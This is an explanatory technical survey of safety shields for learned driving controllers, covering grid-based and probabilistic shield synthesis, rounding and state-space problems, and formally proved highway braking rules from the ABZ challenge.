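When a post-shield has several safe replacements, its choice affects how soon it has to intervene again. The thesis compares two criteria for choosing. *Robustness* is the smallest number of steps in which the car could reach an unsafe state, and *controllability* is the longest delay with which the car could still stay safe. The thesis proves that the two values can differ by any amount. In the experiments, however, they usually led to the same replacement, and robustness takes much less computation.

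### Pedestrians and rounding errors

The second CARLA scenario has pedestrians at a crosswalk. The model assumes that a pedestrian can move up to 1 metre in any direction every half second. A state is unsafe if the car is travelling faster than 2 metres per second, is within 5 metres of the pedestrian, and is further from the crosswalk than the pedestrian is. The rule therefore does not forbid the car from touching a pedestrian at walking speed.

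In some runs, the car entered states for which the shield had no safe action, and the thesis does not define what the shield does there. This cannot happen in the game, where every allowed action leads to a state with another allowed action. Cano Córdoba attributes the problem to rounding, because the simulated car moves continuously while the model moves it from cell to cell, and suggests that a fine enough grid would make these errors negligible. The car never broke the safety rule, but the proof no longer applied once it entered such a state, so only testing supports its safety in those runs.

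Rounding can cause this. At 1 metre per second, a car covers half a metre in half a second, which is a quarter of a 2-metre cell. A model that always rounded to the nearest cell would leave the car in the same place at every step while the real car rolled forward.

### Making a grid safe for continuous motion

In a sound grid, rounding counts as another move by the surroundings. Suppose the slow car is between 40 and 42 metres from the crossing. Half a second later it is between 39.5 and 41.5 metres away, a range that overlaps two cells. The model includes both cells as possible results, and an action is safe only if the car is safe in both. In general, action a can lead from cell C to cell C′ if it can take at least one exact state in C to an exact state in C′.

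Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is safe for the cells is also safe for the continuous system if it applies each cell's allowed actions to every exact state inside that cell. The theorem covers only the states at the moments when the controller acts. To account for a crash between two such moments, the model needs a "crashed" state that the car cannot leave.

Soundness makes the shield more cautious because the algorithm must allow for the car entering the nearer of the two cells at every step. A car moving at 1 metre per second might therefore appear to cover 2 metres every half second, four times its real speed. Smaller cells reduce this error. If the cells are too large, the algorithm may mark every state and find no shield.

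*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of this. A point circles an obstacle at a constant distance, so it never hits the obstacle. But on a coarse square grid, every cell contains some point whose path leads into a cell marked unsafe, and the marks spread until no safe cell is left. Similarly, when the 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues divided its car-following model into about 190,000 cells, the algorithm classified even the starting state as unsafe. Halving the cell width in each of the three dimensions gave 1.5 million cells and a working shield, which took between 13 and 36 minutes to compute.

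The other difficulty is finding which cells an action can lead to. For systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as impacts, no algorithm can compute this exactly in every case. Two practical ways to approximate it are reachability software and sampling. Reachability software computes a set that is certain to contain every possible next state but may also contain impossible ones, so the shield is safe but may be too cautious. Sampling, the method used for the car-following shield, may miss possible next states, so the shield may be unsafe.

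Brorholt and colleagues compared the two methods on a ball that a player has to keep bouncing by hitting it. The reachability software took 41 hours to produce a shield that was safe by construction. With time steps twice as long, it ran for more than 24 hours and then classified the starting state as unsafe. Sampling on the same grid, with four starting points per dimension in each cell, took 19 minutes, and a million test runs produced no failure. But sampling can fail if there are too few points, and tests found an unsafe run with two points per dimension on a coarser grid.

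In *UPPAAL COSHY*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) built the sampling method into UPPAAL, a widely used tool for modelling and checking timed systems. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a grid, and the program returns a shield. A related tool, UPPAAL Stratego, can then train a controller that chooses only from the actions the shield allows. For the ball, the trained controller ran 10,000 times for 120 seconds each without a failure, which shows with 99% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.053% of runs. A controller at that limit would fail about once in every 63 hours of play, which would be far too often for a car.

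The grid is also finite, so a ball or car may move beyond its edge. UPPAAL COSHY can stop with an error, treat everything outside as safe, or treat it as unsafe. Treating the outside as unsafe makes the shield forbid hitting a ball that is already too fast. Treating it as safe gives the player more freedom, but the guarantee then doesn't cover states outside the grid.

### Why the number of states explodes

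Each added variable multiplies the number of states. In the crossing model, a third car would raise the number from 1.15 million to about 1.2 billion, and a fourth to 1.3 trillion. Halving the step size for distance and speed would give about 17 million states for two cars. The algorithm itself is efficient, because the time to solve a game without delay grows in proportion to the number of states, but there are too many states to list.

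The simplest remedy is to keep only the variables relevant to the safety rule, as the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does. A car's route or fuel use, for example, may affect its reward but not whether it can stop. However, a shield that omits a relevant variable can be unsafe.

Choosing better variables can help even more. For the circling point, the researchers replaced the two coordinates with an angle and a distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so the marks cannot spread. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant between hits and bounces. This shrank the grid from 1.43 million cells to 1,300 and cut the synthesis time from 218 seconds to 5. Such a substitution usually requires knowing the physics well enough to find a quantity that stays constant.

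The finished table can also be too large for the small computer in a vehicle. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so UPPAAL COSHY merges them into larger rectangles. For the ball, this reduced 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions without changing any decision. Merging saves memory on the vehicle, but the program still has to compute the full table first.

Designers can compute a separate shield for each of several vehicles. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) does this for a line of cars with adaptive cruise control. When computing each car's shield, designers may assume that the car behind behaves in a certain way, because that car's own shield enforces the behaviour. The total number of states is then the sum of the cars' state counts instead of their product. Without such agreements, separate shields can conflict. Cano Córdoba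 describes, for example, a car that can avoid one pedestrian only by accelerating and another only by braking.

The thesis concludes that the method is not yet ready for real cars. The shields need a model without probabilities, which oversimplifies traffic. The researchers also had to tune a cautious model by hand for each scenario. Preparing for the worst case can also make a car so hesitant that its users lose trust in it.

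### Limits on acceleration and jerk

A car can avoid every obstacle and still injure its passengers by braking too abruptly. Passengers feel *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, as a jolt. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, August 2026) extends the safety game to limits on speed, acceleration, jerk and further rates of change.

Speed is calculated from two successive positions, acceleration from three and jerk from four. If a car is at positions 0, 3, 6 and 8 at four successive steps, its speeds are 3, 3 and 2 cells per step, its accelerations are 0 and −1, and its jerk is −1.

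A jerk limit increases the stopping distance because the car must build up its braking gradually. Suppose a car is coasting at 6 cells per step and can lose at most 2 units of speed per step. Without a jerk limit, it slows to 4, 2 and 0, and covers 6 cells. If its acceleration may change by at most 1 per step, it slows to 5, 3, 1 and 0, and covers 9 cells. A shield that enforces the jerk limit must therefore start braking earlier.

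The straightforward way to compute such a shield is to treat each sequence of recent positions as one state and run the ordinary algorithm. For a jerk limit, this means sequences of four positions. Cano and colleagues show that three are enough, because the position the car is about to move to supplies the fourth. They also prove that a shorter memory is not enough in general. Their proof uses a game in which the car receives a signal and must act on it after passing through a corridor of identical cells, by which time a shorter memory no longer contains the signal.

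The number of sequences grows quickly, and in the worst case the work is proportional to the number of actions times |S|ᵏ⁺¹, where |S| is the number of positions and k is 1 for speed, 2 for acceleration and 3 for jerk. The researchers reduce this work by applying the limits one at a time. They first find the positions from which the car can avoid the obstacle, then consider speeds only for those positions, and then accelerations only for the combinations that remain. This produces the same shield as applying all the limits at once, because a sequence that breaks an earlier limit cannot become safe when another limit is added.

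The tests used simulated cars on two-dimensional grids, with a 60-second time limit on a laptop. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, solving the limits in order took 24 seconds, while the other two methods ran out of time. The lower limits had removed almost 90% of the candidates. On a grid of the same size with looser limits and a higher top speed, the lower limits removed none, and all three methods ran out of time.

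The researchers leave open how these shields affect continuous motion. Rounding is a particular problem because speed, acceleration and jerk are calculated from successive differences between positions, and each difference amplifies the error. If each position is off by up to half a cell, the calculated speed can be off by 1 cell per step, the acceleration by 2 units and the jerk by 4. On a coarse grid, the rounding error in the jerk could exceed the limit the shield is supposed to enforce.

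## Proving a highway braking rule and enforcing it

A proof about the exact, continuous motion of the cars needs no grid, so it avoids rounding errors. People have to find such a proof largely by hand, but it covers every position and speed. In 2025, one team proved a following rule this way on a simulated highway, and several other teams tried different methods on the same highway.

### The ABZ highway challenge

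The task came from ABZ, a conference on formal methods for designing software and systems. Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk wrote it, building on Leuschel and Vu's earlier work on shields. Each team had to make a neural-network driver safe in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. In the single-lane version, the car can accelerate, hold its speed or brake. The multi-lane version adds lane changes. The main requirement in both is that the car never collides with another.

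The organizers supplied two drivers for each version, both trained by reinforcement learning. Training penalized the *base agent* for collisions and rewarded it for driving fast and keeping right. It rewarded the *adversarial agent* for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes. The adversarial agent serves as a stress test, because a careful driver may rarely require a shield to intervene.

The drivers work in cycles, normally of one second. At the start of each cycle, the driver observes its own car and up to four of the nearest cars ahead within 200 metres, then picks an action and keeps to it until the next cycle. Other cars may change their behaviour at any time, so a car in front can start braking just after the observation. At 30 metres per second, the driver's own car travels 30 metres before it can respond. The cycle length therefore serves as the response time ρ in the RSS formula.

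### Proving that the car can always stop

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modeled the single-lane highway in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix computing steps with continuous motion. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic, checks every step of a proof. In the model, a control step sets the cars' accelerations. The cars then move according to the differential equations x′ = v and v′ = a, where x is position, v is speed and a is acceleration. Control and motion alternate any number of times.

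The other car's acceleration can take any value between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration, and can change at any moment. The ego vehicle's acceleration is also unrestricted unless it fails a safety condition, in which case the fallback overrides it and brakes with a force that can vary but never falls below b_min. The ego vehicle's control steps can come at irregular intervals of up to T seconds. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit. The model also requires b_max to be at least b_min, which rules out the case that Koopman and colleagues found.

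The condition for following compares the places where the two cars would come to rest. The front car is assumed to brake at b_max immediately, and the ego vehicle must stop more than a car length behind it, because the model treats each car as a single point. How far the ego vehicle travels depends on its speed v and on the commanded acceleration a, which is negative for braking:

1. If the command is to brake at b_min or harder, the condition uses v²/(2·b_min), because the brakes might deliver only b_min.
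2. If the command is to brake more gently but the car will still stop within T seconds, the condition uses the stopping distance at the commanded deceleration.
3. Otherwise, the car follows the command for T seconds and then brakes at b_min. This adds (1 + a/b_min)·(v·T + ½·a·T²) to the distance in the first case.

In the third case, the car covers a distance of v·T + ½·a·T² before its next decision. Multiplying this distance by a/b_min gives the change in braking distance caused by the change in speed.

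Leaving out the second case would make the rule unsafe. With b_min = 4 and T = 1 second, a car travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared stops after about 67 centimetres. The formula for the third case gives only 62.5 centimetres, because under that formula the car rolls backwards for the rest of the second.

With the starting values from the earlier RSS example (both cars at 30 metres per second, a = 3, b_min = 4, b_max = 8) and T = 1 second, the third case gives 112.5 + 55.1 − 56.25 = 111.4 metres, plus a car length. This equals the RSS distance. However, the RSS formula always assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates during the delay, while the proved condition uses the command being considered, so it requires a smaller gap for gentler commands.

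| Command for the next second | Gap needed, excluding the car length |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 111.4 m |
| Hold the speed | 86.3 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 70.8 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² or harder | 56.3 m |

At a gap of 90 metres, the condition forbids accelerating but allows the car to hold its speed. Below 56.3 metres, braking at b_min might no longer prevent a crash, so the theorem excludes these starting states.

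The theorem covers trips of any length, whereas a simulated run in this challenge lasts a minute or two. Prebet and colleagues proved it with an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every control step and every stretch of motion. Their invariant is, roughly, that the ego vehicle will stop behind the front car if it follows its present command for the rest of the cycle and then brakes at b_min. At the next decision, no time is left in the cycle, so the invariant implies that braking immediately is enough to stop behind the front car. Braking is therefore available as a fallback at every decision, and any other command that meets the condition preserves the invariant for another cycle.

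Suppose the gap is just over 111.4 metres, and the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 metres per second squared while the front car brakes at 8. A second later, the ego vehicle is moving at 33 metres per second and the front car at 22, and the gap has shrunk to 105.9 metres. The ego vehicle now needs 136.1 metres to stop and the front car needs 30.2, a difference of 105.9 metres. The ego vehicle has no margin left and must brake, but can still stop in time.

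KeYmaera X checks the roughly 21,000 steps of this proof in about 15 seconds. The proof treats T, b_min and the other parameters as symbols, so a manufacturer could change their values without redoing the proof. A shield computed on a grid would have to be synthesized again after such a change.

A second theorem covers a car behind that may accelerate up to the speed limit and never brakes for the ego vehicle, whose fallback is then to accelerate. The argument is the same as for the first theorem, but from the viewpoint of an observer travelling at the speed limit, who sees a slower car move backwards and stop when it reaches the limit. Each theorem involves only one other car, so with one car close in front and another closing in from behind, the two theorems could require the ego vehicle to brake and accelerate at once, which is the conflict RSS was designed to avoid.

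### Turning the proof into a check

The theorem is about an idealized controller that may pick any permitted acceleration, not about a neural network. A method called ModelPlex connects the two by deriving a formula from the proved model about the values just before and just after a control decision. If the formula is true, the idealized controller could have made the same decision, so the theorem applies to that decision. The shield only has to evaluate the formula, regardless of how the network reached its decision.

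Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stay at a positive position p and whose controller sets the velocity v directly. ModelPlex derives the condition p + T·v > 0. It also requires that the decision leave the car's position unchanged and reset the clock. If the car is at 10 metres and T is half a second, a velocity of −15 metres per second passes because at least 2.5 metres will be left, but −25 metres per second fails.

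The highway network scores each of its three actions, and the car takes the highest-scoring one. The derived formula always permits braking, and permits holding speed or accelerating if the gap is large enough for that action.

Prebet and colleagues enforced the formula in two ways. The first follows VeriPhy, which replaces a refused action with the fallback, so it is a post-shield. The second is Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018. It checks all the actions and takes the permitted one with the highest score, like a pre-shield. Suppose the gap is 90 metres, where the formula permits holding speed but not accelerating, and the network scores accelerating highest, then holding speed, then braking. The first method makes the car brake, while the second lets it hold its speed.

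Justified Speculative Control normally restricts the network only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, because the proof doesn't apply otherwise. The simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most situations. The researchers therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, and widened the range of permitted speeds because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the limits. When the state violates the invariant, this version still leaves the network in control, although braking would often make a crash less severe.

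### A brake command that could accelerate the car

The proof did not apply to the drivers that the organizers supplied. In the written task, braking always slows a moving car, but in the supplied simulator configuration, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then moved the actual speed towards the target. If a car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" changed the target to 15 and the car accelerated. Likewise, "accelerate" could slow the car.

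This kind of error is dangerous because it affects the fallback. A shield could correctly detect that the car was too close, command it to brake, and speed it up instead. Prebet and colleagues found the problem when they compared the agents' actions with the specification. They switched to a configuration that sets the acceleration directly and trained new networks. They acknowledge that the error is not always in the simulator, and that without a written specification it would have been less clear whether to change the simulator or the model.

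### Crashes that ordinary simulation missed

The first new network had two layers of 256 neurons. In 1,000 simulated runs with ordinary traffic, Prebet and colleagues recorded no crashes. That result shows only that, with 99% confidence, fewer than 0.46% of such runs end in a crash.

They then used a verifier called NCubeV to search for every state in which the invariant held but the network chose an action that failed the check. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 regions of such states. The researchers simulated the network from representative states in these regions and found 538 crashes when the front car drove normally, all of which braking could have prevented. They found 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

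The training explains much of this. The simulator drives the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard. The training runs also seem to have started from a narrow range of situations, and they always gave the ego vehicle full braking power, although the specification allows for less. In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) handled unpredictable surroundings differently and analysed how well a driver on the same highway stays safe when its environment is disturbed.

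The researchers also tested the network behind cars that made emergency stops, with the ego vehicle's braking limited to b_min. Without a shield, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With either shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. All these runs began in states from which braking could prevent a crash, as the theorem requires.

In ordinary traffic, Justified Speculative Control did not lower the average reward, which was 17.63 with or without it. Replacing refused actions with braking lowered the reward by about 5%, to 16.72. The car held its speed in 6.3% of steps under Justified Speculative Control, but never when braking replaced refused actions. These results support letting the network choose among the safe actions, although the two methods scored the same when the front car made an emergency stop.

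The researchers trained a second network differently. Four fifths of its training runs started in states that satisfied the invariant, and in each cycle a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. The network was also much smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. Even without a shield, it had no crashes in 1,000 runs in which front cars braked.

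NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions for this network in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the cars in front braked, so random tests can miss thousands of avoidable crashes even after training has improved. The counts are higher than for the first network, but this doesn't mean the second one crashes more often, because they depend on how the verifier divides the states into regions, and many of those states may be rare in traffic.

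Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 of the cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with braking front cars, the ego vehicle crashed even when it made an emergency stop. This happened because the simulator calculates motion in short steps instead of continuously. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and a simulator moves it every tenth of a second at the speed it had when the step began. The simulated car stops after 91.5 metres, while a real one would stop after 90. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error falls to 15 centimetres. With finer steps, the emergency stops no longer ended in crashes, but the car still crashed under the network's control in almost all the cases.

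In *verification-guided shielding*, a verifier first identifies the inputs for which it has proved the network safe, and the shield runs only on the rest. This would save little computation on the highway, where the check takes a few multiplications, but it helps when a shield has to solve a difficult problem at every step. However, the verifier must run again whenever the network changes.

### Checking the rule instead of the motion

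In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built a post-shield from a few readable rules. They wrote the rules in Asmeta, a set of tools for writing, checking and running rule-based models. The main rule replaces the driver's action with braking whenever the gap is no larger than the RSS distance. An optional rule makes the car accelerate when the gap exceeds that distance by a wide margin, such as 70%. A third moves the car to the right-hand lane when that lane is free. The last two rules go beyond what a shield normally does, because they can replace actions that are already safe.

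The team used a model checker to prove that the program always issues the command the rules require. For example, if the gap is too small, the next command is to brake. This result is weaker than the theorem by Prebet and colleagues because it doesn't include the motion of the cars, so it doesn't prove that braking prevents a crash. This limitation matters because Bombarda and colleagues used the supplied drivers, whose "brake" command could fail to slow the car.

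The tests covered 24 combinations of driver, number of lanes, rule and cycle length. Each was run 50 times for up to 100 seconds. Without the shield, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash, compared with one of 800 with it. But 200 of those 210 crashes came from the adversarial agents, which crashed in every unshielded run. The other ten came from the base agent on the multi-lane highway. The base agent never crashed on a single lane, so those tests are no evidence that the shield made it safer.

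The only crash with the shield happened on the multi-lane highway with an adversarial agent and a one-second cycle. The ego vehicle could observe only the four nearest cars ahead, and all four were in other lanes. The nearest car in its own lane became visible only as the ego vehicle overtook another car, which was too late. The shield does nothing when no car is observed in front, so it did not intervene while that car was hidden.

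Bombarda and colleagues report that halving the cycle to half a second solved the problem, since there were no crashes in the original 50 runs at that setting or in 50 more. This is weak evidence, because even if the true crash rate were still one in 50, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no crashes in 100 runs. A shorter cycle gives the car more time to react once it sees the hidden car, but doesn't make the hidden car visible any sooner.

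The distance the car travelled also differed greatly between the rules. The table shows the average distance on a single lane with a one-second cycle.

| Shield | Base agent | Adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | 0.08 km, always crashed |
| Brake below a fixed worst-case distance | 0.08 km | 1.34 km |
| Brake below the RSS distance | 0.89 km | 1.47 km |
| Also accelerate when the gap is large | 1.44 km | 1.47 km |

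The worst-case distance assumes that the ego vehicle is at top speed and the front car is stationary, whatever their actual speeds. With this rule, the base agent averaged less than 1 metre per second, partly because the rule was too cautious. The shield slowed the car until the car in front drove out of sight and then stopped intervening, but the base agent also slowed down by itself on the empty road until it stopped. The adversarial agent always tried to accelerate, so it travelled 1.34 kilometres under the same rule.

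With the RSS rule, the driver trained to crash travelled further than the one trained to drive well. However, the shield was replacing about half of the crash-trained driver's actions, so it did much of the driving. The program needed at most about 6 seconds of computing time for a run with 200 decisions, or 0.03 seconds per decision, a small fraction of a half-second cycle.

### Fixed distances and distances that depend on speed

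*Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes a pre-shield that runs in ProB, a tool for executing and checking formal models. The formal model attaches a condition to each action, and in every cycle ProB gives the network only the actions whose conditions are true.

The first version used fixed distances on a three-lane highway. The car could not accelerate when it was less than 40 metres behind the car in front, or hold its speed when it was less than 30 metres behind. The share of runs without a crash rose from 45.4% to 91.8% for one driver, and from 78.5% to 97.4% for another trained with a larger penalty for collisions.

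Almost all of the second driver's remaining crashes happened because the simulator's settings did not let the car go slower than 20 metres per second, so it ran into slower cars while obeying the command to slow down. With a slightly lower minimum speed, the car sometimes fell behind all the others and drove alone, which avoided collisions without testing the driver. Vu therefore trained new drivers that could choose speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second and received more reward for driving fast. Leuschel wrote a second shield that used the RSS distance. The table shows the share of 1,000 one-minute runs without a crash.

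| Driver | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Larger collision penalty | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

For the first two drivers, the shields differ by a single crash in 1,000 runs, which is too little to rank them. The difference is clear for the adversarial driver. A fixed distance of 40 metres can be ample at low speed but far too short at high speed, where this driver spent much of its time. The RSS shield barely slowed the base driver, whose average speed fell from 21.0 to 20.8 metres per second. The base driver also travelled slightly further because its runs no longer ended early.

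Most of the adversarial driver's remaining crashes happened at top speed, when the car needed more room to brake than it could see. At 40 metres per second, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 200 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. A shield could prevent these crashes by assuming that there is a stationary car just out of sight, but this would force the driver to slow down even when the road looks empty.

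Vu describes the RSS shield as preliminary and does not give a complete proof for it. He and Leuschel improved it by replaying simulated crashes, changing its conditions and checking that the new version blocked the decision that had led to the crash. This method finds mistakes efficiently, but only those that show up in simulation.

Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, searched for unsafe states while the car was driving. In each cycle, the network ranks its actions, and the shield updates a formal model with the latest observation. A model checker then goes through the actions in ranked order, searching for any way each could break the safety rule before the next cycle. The car takes the first action for which the checker finds no violation. The search covers only the current situation and a short time ahead, so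 it avoids the enormous tables of a precomputed shield. In tests on one-lane and three-lane highways, the researchers found that the shield effectively prevented collisions with only a small loss of driving efficiency.

Their safety rule requires a time to collision of at least 2 seconds with every other car, a threshold they take from Japanese and United Nations guidelines. As with the fixed threshold in the emergency-braking example, a fast car can satisfy this rule even when a crash is already unavoidable. If a car starts braking at 4 metres per second squared when it is two seconds from a stationary car, it can stop in time only from speeds up to 16 metres per second. Checking one cycle ahead would be enough if the rule described a true safe region, as the invariant of Prebet and colleagues does. With the two-second rule, the search would have to cover the full time the car needs to stop.

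## Shields that accept a small risk of collision

A worst-case shield can make a car undrivable near pedestrians. Someone chatting to a friend right beside the car's path could, in the worst case, step in front of the car at any moment, so the car has to stop before reaching them and wait for as long as they stand there. In a parking lot, where people walk between the cars, it might hardly move.

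Sensors that occasionally fail cause a similar problem. If the model assumes they can fail at any moment, there may be no safe action, but leaving failures out of the model ignores a real danger. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a compromise that assigns such events a probability and keeps the overall risk of harm low.

### Calculating the risk of an action

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. It replaces the opponent in the safety game with chance. Designers choose a number of steps h, called the horizon, and compute p_h(s), the lowest achievable probability of harm within h steps of state s. This probability is 1 if s is a crash state. For any other state, p_0(s) is 0, and

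p_h(s) = the minimum over all actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{h−1}(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For a single action, it gives the risk of taking that action now and acting as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose the car in the earlier slippery-road example has a 10% chance of sliding one extra cell whenever it moves. A car at distance 8 and speed 3 that coasts will have 5 free cells left, or 4 if it slides. It can always stop within 5 cells, but with 4 it hits the wall only if it also slides on both of its remaining moves. The risk of a collision after coasting is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The worst-case shield forbids coasting here, but a shield that accepts a 1% risk allows it.

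The horizon has to be finite because even a very unlikely event will almost certainly happen if the machine runs forever. A shield with an infinite horizon would therefore be nearly as strict as a worst-case one. Designers might set the horizon to the length of a mission, the life of a battery or the time a safety procedure takes.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

With an *absolute threshold*, an action is allowed if the probability of avoiding harm after it is at least λ. With a *relative threshold*, that probability must be at least λ times the probability for the safest available action. Cano Córdoba gives an example in which the safest action avoids harm with probability 0.75 and λ is 0.6. The absolute threshold blocks any action below 0.6, while the relative threshold allows any action at or above 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

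An absolute threshold is stricter in dangerous states, but it may block every action. If the safest action avoids harm with probability 0.5, a threshold of 0.6 blocks them all, and the shield has to fall back on the safest action anyway. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, chose a relative threshold because it always leaves at least one action.

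A value of 0.6 is useful only for explaining the arithmetic, because both thresholds would then allow an action with a 40% chance of harm when the safest action carries no risk. Even a relative threshold of 0.99 would allow the car to take a 1% risk when it could take none.

Some researchers compare the probabilities of harm instead. A shield might allow an action only if its risk is at most twice the lowest achievable risk. It would block every risky action when a risk-free one exists, but accept a 20% risk when the lowest is 10%. A figure for a "relative threshold" therefore means little unless the designers state which probabilities they compare.

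Accepting some risk can improve performance. In a simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flew between buildings, and the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. The researchers limited the risk over 20 steps to 0, 3% or 5%. With a limit of zero, the drone learned to fly around the buildings. With the other two limits, it flew between them but kept further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. With these limits, it also learned faster and earned more reward than with a limit of zero or no shield, but it violated safety more often during training than with a limit of zero.

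### Small risks add up

A limit on each decision does not limit the risk of the whole trip. The survey illustrates this with a thought experiment. The probability of harm over four steps must not exceed 0.1, which is true as long as the controller takes a risky action, B, at most once. The controller has made one decision and now wants to take B. The shield could follow one of three policies:

- It allows B, because the controller can still meet the limit by acting safely from now on.
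- It allows B only if the controller has not already taken it.
- It never allows B.

The survey adopts the first policy, and acknowledges that it allows the controller to take B at every step and break the limit. The second policy requires the shield to track past risks, including those that caused no harm, and tends to be cautious and hard to compute. The third works in this example, but in other cases it can block every action even when a safe strategy exists.

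*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shield that checks each decision separately lets the total risk exceed the limit. A controller can take or avoid a 10% risk at each of two decisions, and then faces a 10% risk that it cannot avoid. Its total risk is 10% if it avoids both optional risks, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. With a limit of 20%, the shield allows the first risk because taking it and then acting safely gives a total of 19%. If nothing bad happens, the same calculation at the second decision again gives 19%, so the shield allows that risk too. The controller can therefore take both risks, which brings the total to 27.1%.

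If a shield allows a small risk at each step, the total risk of a crash can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Cano Córdoba describes a state in which one action either causes a crash or returns the car to the same state. If the chance of a crash is 1% each time, a shield with a relative threshold of 0.99 always allows this action. A controller that repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance of crashing.

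As an illustration not taken from these studies, suppose a shield permits a 0.1% risk of collision in each 20-second period. If a car took that full risk every time, and the risks were independent, its risk of collision over an hour (180 periods) would be 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰, or about 16.5%. Keeping the hourly risk to 0.1% would require a limit of about 1 in 180,000 per period. The controller might rarely take the risks that the shield permits, but the shield is used because nobody has proved that the controller is safe.

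### A risk budget for the whole trip

A worst-case shield blocks only the actions it must. Heck and colleagues proved that a shield cannot do this in general if it has to enforce a limit between 0 and 100% on the total risk. Suppose a car is equally likely to arrive at either of two junctions, and at each it can either drive safely or take an action that certainly causes a crash. A controller that causes a crash at only one of the junctions meets a 50% limit, but one that causes a crash at both does not. When the car is at the left junction, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done at the right one. To enforce the limit, it must block the crash-causing action at one of the junctions at least some of the time, so it will interfere with a controller that already meets the limit.

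Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An *optimistic* shield adds up the risks taken so far and assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It never interferes with a controller that meets the risk limit, but it cannot guarantee that the risk stays within that limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in those situations. It provides that guarantee, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a worst-case shield.

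A third type begins by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds decisions from a log of past behaviour, one at a time, as long as the worst total risk stays within the limit. This shield was safe and allowed considerably more actions, though it may need a very large log. It can be extended between runs, but extending it during a run can break the guarantee.

Another solution, described in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), is to give the controller a risk budget and let it choose how to divide it among the possible next states. At the two junctions, it could assign a budget of 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. The shield then has the planned risk for each state, so it can enforce the limit without ruling out any strategy that meets it.

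In the example with two optional risks, the controller would start with a budget of 20%. If it takes the first risk, there is a 10% chance of harm, and the remaining budget v must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2, so v is at most 11.1%. This covers the unavoidable 10% risk at the end, but the second optional risk would require 19%, so the shield blocks it.

### A shield for valet parking

As part of the European research project FOCETA, Cano Córdoba built a shield with a relative threshold for a self-parking car. He describes it as the first use of a probabilistic shield in a realistic driving simulation. A planner draws a path through the parking lot, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning follows it using the pedals and the steering wheel. The shield can override the pedals but not the steering.

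The model of the car comes from a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of a real vehicle called the Simrod. The researchers could not see inside the simulation, so they set a speed and a pedal command, ran it for a short time and recorded the result. They did this 100 times for each combination of 11 speeds and 7 pedal commands, for a total of 7,700 runs. They based the model's probability for each change in speed on how often that change occurred in the runs. To model the distance travelled, they fitted a single factor to each combination of speed and pedal command and rounded the resulting distance down to a whole number of cells. This rounding can make a slow car appear to stand still, as in the earlier crossing example.

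At every step, each pedestrian in the model moves by a random amount along two axes, regardless of how they moved before. The movement along each axis has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second for adults, 1 for elderly people and 3 for children. A child who has just run towards the car's path is therefore as likely to turn back as to keep running. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that this is unrealistic but considers it less of a problem because pedestrians are slow.

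It could still matter for someone who crosses steadily. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds. With half-second steps, a length chosen here for illustration, an adult in the model has only about a 2% chance of getting that far in a given direction, because the random steps largely cancel out. The model therefore underestimates ordinary walking, though it also exaggerates sudden jumps.

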